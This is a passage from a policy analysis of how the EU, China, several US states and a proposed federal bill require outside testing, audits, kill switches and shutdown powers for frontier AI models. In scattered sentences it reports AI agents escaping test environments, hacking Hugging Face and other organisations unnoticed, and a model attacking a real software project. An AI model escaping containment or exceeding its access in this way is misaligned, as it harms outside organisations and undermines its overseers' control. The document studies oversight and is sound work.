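The details are in a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission released in July 2025. A provider that does not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to first write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. The signatory then runs light tests at points it chooses during development, such as after a set amount of computation. Before release, it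 must do a full assessment covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testers must try at least as hard as a relevant attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them, which could in principle halt a training run. But the company sets the limits and judges whether its model exceeds them, and it can launch the model without approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

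| Event | What the AI Office receives | Deadline under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model will pass 10^25 operations | Notification | Two weeks after the provider knows |
| The company approves its safety framework | The unredacted framework | Five business days after approval, which must come within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
| Release | A report with test results and the case for accepting the risks | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
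| The model stays on sale | An updated report | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | First incident report | Two days after the company learns its model was involved |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | First incident report | Five days |
| A death | First incident report | Ten days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | First incident report | 15 days |

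The deadline for the report is the weak point, because a company can submit it on the day it launches the model, or three weeks later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim version. The Office may already know a good deal about the model from the notification and from regular talks with the company, but it cannot count on reading the full safety argument in time to object.

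The report must be unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. This exception could matter for American companies, whose models may now go through classified tests in the United States. The public gets less information, since signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive material.

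### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

Signatories must test a model themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk, as part of the full assessment before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of testing models, and good information security. Signatories must give them adequate access and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests, about a week more than METR had with GPT-5.

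A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To meet this test, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, and the signatory must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that has been through the Code's full process, or one that was on the market before the Code came out, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

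A model that substantially advances the frontier should not qualify for the exemption from outside testing, because it would score higher than its predecessors on the benchmarks. But companies may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. An exempted model can also become the reference for the next one, once the company has completed the rest of the process and reported to the AI Office. A company that improves its models in many small steps might therefore make large gains in ability between outside tests, although it would have to justify each comparison to the Office.

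The Code also excuses a signatory from external evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. The search must start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, companies could plausibly use this exception often. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

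Under the Code's definition, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. METR's unpaid work at Anthropic easily meets this definition, but it is less clear that Accenture's does, because Anthropic pays for it. The company chooses the evaluator and afterwards explains the choice to the regulator, the AI Office. According to The Decoder, an early draft called for independent expert testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", but the final rule on external evaluation does not name the AI Office as a tester.

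Outsiders get firmer rights once a model is on sale, which helps the public learn about its faults, but only after people have started using it. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators working inside OpenAI have no comparable guarantee.

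Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed. These four companies must still meet the duties in Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU, but that article does not require outside evaluators. They could try to persuade the Commission that their own testing is enough.

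### The Commission's power to inspect and stop a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company. After consulting a board of national representatives, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

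Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can extend to the model's weights, the machines that run it and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the inspectors do, which would keep their test questions secret. On paper, this goes well beyond what AISI can ask for and resembles the access that auditors would have at AAL-3 on the scale of assurance levels.

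The Commission finds its experts through public calls or takes them from its scientific panel. The company under review can object to an expert but has no say in the appointment. When the Commission judges independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all worked under agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI in that time. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission would lose some of the most experienced evaluators if it read the rules strictly, and would invite doubts about their independence if it read them leniently.

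Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to add safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company commits to its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

The implementing regulation adds an emergency power, in force since 10 August. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and it makes an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. The company may release the model unless the Commission blocks it, and the Commission may not receive the company's full report until the day of release.

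Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to its model. Before imposing any fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

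### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". Its first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received the requests, which covered copyright as well as safety.

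The Commission hardened its tone after AI agents broke into outside organisations over the summer. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

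In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The office sent the requests after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Its ability to follow up in this way is a clear gain over the British and American arrangements, in which officials who find a voluntary answer inadequate can do little more than ask again or, as with Fable 5, use a power meant for something else.

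Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the difficult cases as those in which a model escapes while a company is still testing it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify can fall due before training begins. If the exclusion applies to these cases, the Act will place few limits on a company's internal use of an unreleased model, where some of the worst behaviour of 2026 appeared. The argument for exclusion is weaker where the model was already on sale.

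The reporting rules have also drawn early criticism. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If Benifei is right, OpenAI either published its account within those five days or reported the breach to the AI Office late.

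Staffing limits what the Commission can do with its powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is far fewer than AISI, which has no legal powers. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider, ordered a recall or compelled anyone to open a model for inspection.

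### China's test before a public service opens

Chinese rules apply to the service that the public uses rather than to the model behind it. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The measures exempt development and use that do not involve offering a service to the public in mainland China, so they do not require review of a training run or a company's internal use.

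The developer does the assessment itself or hires a testing firm. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the method in February 2024, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, keeps most of it. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern "core socialist values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state and damaging the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

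The company draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Staff must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable.

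The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there question the model themselves through test accounts, then pass the application to the national office, which makes the final decision. Companies cannot fully predict the outcome from the written pass marks. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process had taken months.

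The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024 and for more than 700 a year later. Products built on a model that has already passed generally need only a simpler local registration. The CAC publishes the names of the services that pass, but not their test results.

### Severe risks in Europe, content in China

China's requirement is stronger, because a company that fails the test cannot lawfully launch its service. The number of filings shows that a government can require approval before release without closing down the market, although it does not measure how many companies gave up or how much the delays cost them.

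The method would be hard to transfer to severe risks. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. A censor may tolerate that rate, but a model that gave usable help with a biological weapon once in 1,000 attempts could be far too dangerous to release. Officials can also judge a political answer by reading it, while testing for help with weapons or for loss of control takes specialists, long tasks and an argument about what the results mean. Chinese authorities have discussed these dangers in their guidance on AI safety, but the filing test does not focus on them.

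The EU's rules cover the dangers relevant to a debate on catastrophic risk, and they apply earlier, because the Commission learns of a large model before or during training. The company then decides whether to release the model, unless officials intervene. A company that wanted to release a risky model in Europe would have to give the regulator its reasons in writing and risk a recall or a fine. This is weaker than a licence requirement but stricter than the voluntary systems.

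Reviewers are independent in different ways in the two systems. An outside evaluator under the European Code is independent of the state and, by definition, of the company, but the company selects it. Experts whom the Commission appoints are independent of the company, but they answer to the Commission, which writes the detailed rules, investigates breaches and imposes the fines. Companies can, however, challenge its decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

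In China, a company tests its own model first, and officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then repeat the test. These officials are independent of the company but not of the state, and the CAC is also an office of the ruling Communist Party. Part of the test is whether a model will criticise the government, so the CAC has an interest in the results. No outside body checks its judgement or publishes a second opinion.

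## Audit and testing rules in California, Illinois and Massachusetts

No American law requires a company to let outsiders test how dangerous its models are. Three states have moved towards such a requirement, each learning from earlier attempts. California's legislature passed a bill requiring audits in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. The Massachusetts Senate voted that month for regular outside tests of the models. In November, California's government recommended independent testing from training onwards.

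Unlike Britain, these states have no shortage of companies to regulate. California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

### The audit that Newsom vetoed

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered the largest AI models. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year and allowed the state's attorney general to read the auditor's report.

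Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, his main objection was that it covered all large models regardless of risk, rather than high-risk models of any size. Size is a crude guide to risk, since a small model that controls industrial equipment could do more damage than a large one that drafts advertisements. But a rule based on size would probably have covered the right companies, because the models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 came from the largest developers.

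Newsom had also asked a group of AI researchers for advice. According to eWeek, they agreed with him in June 2025 that lawmakers should consider more than a model's size, and they treated outside risk evaluation as a key part of regulation.

### Disclosure under SB 53

SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, briefly contained an audit duty too. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments that would require yearly audits, putting the researchers' advice on outside assessment into law. The auditors would have checked only whether each developer followed its own safety protocols, a much narrower task than evaluating the risks. Lawmakers delayed the duty until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow. By September they had removed it to satisfy opponents and had limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million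 in revenue, according to the committee's later analysis.

The law Newsom signed relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The bill also dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", leaving the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

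Supporters see disclosure as a sensible first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure gives them evidence for later rules. In Carnegie's account, the state trusts companies to manage the risks and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

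So far California has mostly trusted AI companies rather than verified their claims. The state can investigate a company it suspects, but no expert routinely checks the others. Public disclosures can also be too reassuring. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, for example, left out the company's doubts about how far AI had sped up its research. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

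### Two laws to create a supply of reviewers

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the people and organizations that review AI systems. SB 813 sets up a process for the state to approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would review AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The federal FRONTIER Act would also use IVOs. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

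Neither law appears to require a developer to hire anyone. About two weeks after signing them, Newsom was still asking officials whether the state should require large developers to use IVOs. But the laws could remove a common objection to mandatory review, that no recognised profession exists to do it.

Newsom's executive order gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs. A second deadline, apparently for the registry of auditors, is 1 December 2027, a month before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. The companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of 2026 will have to choose them before California has approved or registered any.

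### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom issued that order on 18 September, after a summer in which AI agents had hacked outside companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. It also cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. He gave the agency until 16 November to advise him on the feasibility and likely effect of four changes to state law:

- requiring large developers to host IVOs on their premises for regular audits and evaluations, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do voluntarily with private evaluators;
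- having safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep checking;
- widening the list of incidents that companies must report to include more cases of lost control over a model.

Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The kill switch is the clearest example. Four outside experts advised the agency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute.

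The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main ones. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". They would also need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

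The baseline standards could matter as much as the testing. Under SB 53, each developer writes the rules it must follow. If the state wrote the minimum rules, a verifier could fail a company for weak safeguards even if the company had never promised better ones. Regulators would still have to define "safe enough" in terms a verifier could apply, which nobody has yet managed for risks such as loss of control.

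Applying standards to "all AI companies" also departs from California law, which reserves its heavier duties for the richest developers. It addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but it could burden start-ups that pose little danger. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the baseline requirements very light for small companies and requiring outside tests only of powerful models.

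Testing during training would let reviewers examine a model before the company starts using it internally, which Illinois's yearly audit does not guarantee. But the governor's office describes the power to stop a model as an emergency measure. A company whose model did poorly in an ordinary test might still be able to release it, unless lawmakers attach some other consequence to a bad result.

A shutdown order would be most useful against a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but it could cause the same problems as the federal order against Fable 5. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, praised the California report for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If a bill includes that guidance, California could write the procedure before it needs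 to order a shutdown.

Bullock also said the report includes a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's summary describes a power to cap it. A ban would bind companies at once, while a cap would apply only after an official set it.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". AVERI, the auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, urged Newsom not to wait, and to call a special session of the legislature or use powers he already has. Newsroom America's article draws on the governor's own press releases and, unsurprisingly, every reaction in it is favourable. It includes no response from the companies that would have to pay for the testing. In 2025, legislators gave way to opponents of a much lighter audit.

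### What Illinois will audit

Illinois adopted an audit duty after two larger states had backed away from one. New York's legislature included one in its RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

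The audit requirement starts a year later, on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company must then hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor will check the developer's compliance with the law and assess the internal controls meant to ensure it. DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit more narrowly, as a check of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks.

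The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, according to a guide by the software distributor Carahsoft. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, and to update those employees monthly on the status of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An auditor could learn a good deal from these employee reports if it were allowed to see them.

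Trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that the audit duty was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The NYU center calls the trade groups' argument weak. The delay until 2028 and California's registry should ease the shortage of qualified auditors. The lack of safety standards is a harder problem, which Illinois largely avoids by having auditors apply each company's own framework.

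The penalties in Illinois are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that the audit duty covers, $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of revenue, compared with an EU maximum of at least 3 per cent. A first offence might cost about as much as one AAL-2 audit, so harm to a company's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

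### How a company can comply and still release a dangerous model

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to give every new model an exam of 500 biology questions, and to add strong safeguards if the model scores above 80 per cent. Its next model scores 74 per cent, and the company publishes the result, files its reports on time and releases the model with light safeguards. An auditor in Illinois would find that the company had done everything it promised.

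The exam, however, covers textbook facts. The model is much better at working out why a beginner's laboratory procedure has failed and how to fix it, which none of the questions cover. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would value that help far more than a list of facts. An evaluator assessing the danger, rather than the company's compliance, could have measured how much further beginners got with the model than without it.

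The Illinois audit also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to fail than one that makes few commitments. Public criticism of weak frameworks may offset this incentive a little, and California's proposed baseline standards would offset it more directly.

Compliance audits can find problems that model testing would miss. If a company has promised to monitor everything its models do internally but has left out half of its systems, an auditor who reads the logs and interviews staff might notice, while an evaluator who only questions the model will not. The two kinds of review work best together, and Massachusetts would require both.

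### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts rules are in Section 164 of S.3228, the state Senate's version of a large economic development bill. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that leading AI developers would have to have the catastrophic risks from their models independently reviewed at least once every 120 days. Evaluators would judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined much as in SB 53, and would not have to accept the developer's own guidelines as the test. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development. A separate yearly audit would check compliance, much as in Illinois.

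The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, from the same period, contains similar provisions and shows how the cycle might work. After publishing each of its regular risk reports, a developer would have 30 days to engage at least one outside evaluator, who would cover every category of catastrophic risk. The evaluator could then test whether the company's latest account of the dangers was right. The developer would also have to keep the unredacted report of each yearly audit for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards, which would help investigators if something went wrong later.

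| | California, SB 1047 | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | Massachusetts, Section 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 2026 | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Passed by the Senate only |
| What outsiders check | Compliance | Nothing routinely | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance, and separately the danger of the models |
| How often | Yearly | – | Yearly | Yearly for compliance; at least every 120 days for danger |
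| What the state can do | Sue over a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Seek fines | Seek fines | Publicise danger, but not halt development because of it |

### How many models fit between two reviews

Developers now release models more often than the 120-day reviews take place. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, Google would release nearly ten models in 120 days and about 30 in the year between two Illinois audits.

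The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. Seven busy weeks may not be typical, some of the models were closely related, and one evaluation could cover several of them. Even so, a model released just after a review could be in use for almost four months before the next review was due. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 84 days later, on 1 September. If a review had ended on 8 June, the next would not have been due until early October. By then, Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in AISI's July test.

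A fixed interval prevents a company from putting off a review by calling its new model a minor update. It would also catch changes in safeguards or in how people use an old model. But a law meant to find dangers before release would need a second trigger, such as a new model that scores clearly higher than the last one evaluated. The EU's voluntary code relies on roughly this trigger alone. A law with both triggers would limit how long a series of small improvements could escape outside testing.

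### Anthropic and OpenAI disagree

Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI and Google oppose the proposal. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI wrote to the negotiators in August asking them to copy Illinois instead.

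OpenAI warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers fear. It also wants states to have the same rules. Donnie Fowler, who runs the company's state policy work, said differences between them just cause confusion and do not make anyone safer.

The warning about delay is less convincing because companies would not have to wait for the result of a review. Massachusetts would schedule reviews by the calendar and could not use them to halt development, so a company could apparently release a useful security model as soon as it was ready. Evaluations would still take up safety staff's time, and a company might delay a launch to avoid releasing a model just before a bad report, but these burdens are much smaller than those of a licence.

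The Massachusetts proposal mostly adds to the Illinois rules without contradicting them, so complying with both would take more work but would not be confusing. A company could use much of the same compliance audit in both states and then do the extra evaluations for Massachusetts.

Fowler compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison helps his opponents more than he may have intended. A light yearly inspection is enough for a car partly because the manufacturer had to meet public safety standards before selling it, whereas AI developers mostly set their own standards.

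OpenAI could make a better case by citing the shortage of evaluators. If six developers each needed three evaluations a year, covering every category of catastrophic risk, the few hundred people in the field would have to produce 18 evaluations on top of their existing work, and some would probably be rushed. Money is a smaller obstacle. At the price Brundage and colleagues give for the lightest kind of audit, three a year would cost each developer $0.9 million to $1.8 million, which is less than 0.4 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered.

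Both companies also have commercial reasons for their positions, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Anthropic already publishes long risk reports and has METR working inside the company, so the rules would require less change from it than from most rivals. OpenAI recently began admitting evaluators, but on temporary terms it negotiated itself.

### Whether Massachusetts will act before 5 January

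According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the state House passed its version of the bill, H.5576, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. That version contains nothing about frontier AI. The Senate passed its own version, which includes Section 164, on 24 July. On 30 July each chamber appointed three negotiators to agree on a single text. One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. He told an Axios event that regulating AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

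In earlier years, the practical deadline was the end of July. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reports that new rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions after that date to vote on bills that negotiators have settled. The final deadline is now 5 January 2027, when the session ends. Unfinished bills do not carry over to the new legislature, which meets the next day.

The negotiators were still talking on 3 December. Aaron Michlewitz, the lead House negotiator, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. Section 164 is part of a bill that also contains housing, business and other provisions. Legislators who want those provisions may accept the AI rules to get them, or the negotiators may drop the AI rules to save the bill. Governor Maura Healey, who would also have to agree, left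 AI safeguards out of her original proposal and has been trying to attract AI companies to the state.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress could override much of this state regulation by passing a federal law, which is called pre-emption. In the summer of 2025, the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS notes that the Trump administration has continued to oppose state rules for frontier AI, and members of Congress have tried again with bills that would override state rules in exchange for some federal regulation.

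Two proposals from 2026 show what the exchange might look like. In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role in enforcement, according to Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

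The effect of federal pre-emption on safety would depend on what replaced the state rules. A federal power to block a dangerous model would be stronger than anything Illinois has enacted or Massachusetts has proposed, so it might justify losing the state audits. If Congress pre-empted the state rules and required only disclosure, the country would lose its only compulsory outside audit. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states may exceed.

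Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. If Congress passed a three-year override early in 2027 and it covered audits, Illinois's first audits could slip from 2028 to 2030. Congress may well decide whether to displace state audits before any results are available.

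## The FRONTIER Act and its licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, is the most detailed plan for replacing state audits with federal ones. It would require the largest AI companies to hire government-licensed private reviewers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would also let the secretary of commerce halt a model, or its training, in an emergency.

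### From optional certificates to compulsory assessment

In a 2023 paper, Gillian Hadfield, who advised California's government in 2026, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a market of licensed private regulators. The policy researcher Dean Ball built on their idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable if, for example, a model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

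Ball defends this protection by comparing AI to a public utility. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that without the protection, a company selling general intelligence could face claims over almost anything people do. He also doubts that a single regulator could keep up with the technology, and expects competing regulators to discover better methods.

Competition among private regulators could also reward the most lenient one. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if a regulator lost its licence, every company it had certified would lose its legal protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator used by careless rivals.

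The FRONTIER Act keeps the competing, licensed private bodies but requires the largest companies to take part, and it protects the verifiers from lawsuits instead of the companies. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would issue the licences and write detailed rules, whereas Ball wanted a commission without broad rule-making power. The Act also drops his safeguard against leniency, because a company whose verifier lost its licence would apparently only have to hire another.

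The lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, first proposed IVOs in the Great American AI Act. They released the 269-page draft for public comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft also covered workforce training and AI literacy, among other subjects, and that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it.

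The sponsors then put the rules for frontier models into a separate bill. They shortened the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes this change. But the sponsors left out whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's main provisions. This omission also hurts verifiers, since worried employees could tell them where to look.

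### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
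| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Register with the government; publish and follow a safety framework; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the same period | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

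The middle tier's revenue threshold works out at about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million in the California and Illinois laws. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were, unless it belonged to a corporate group with enough revenue.

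The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from a regulator who wants to expand the rules. This restriction would be a problem if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

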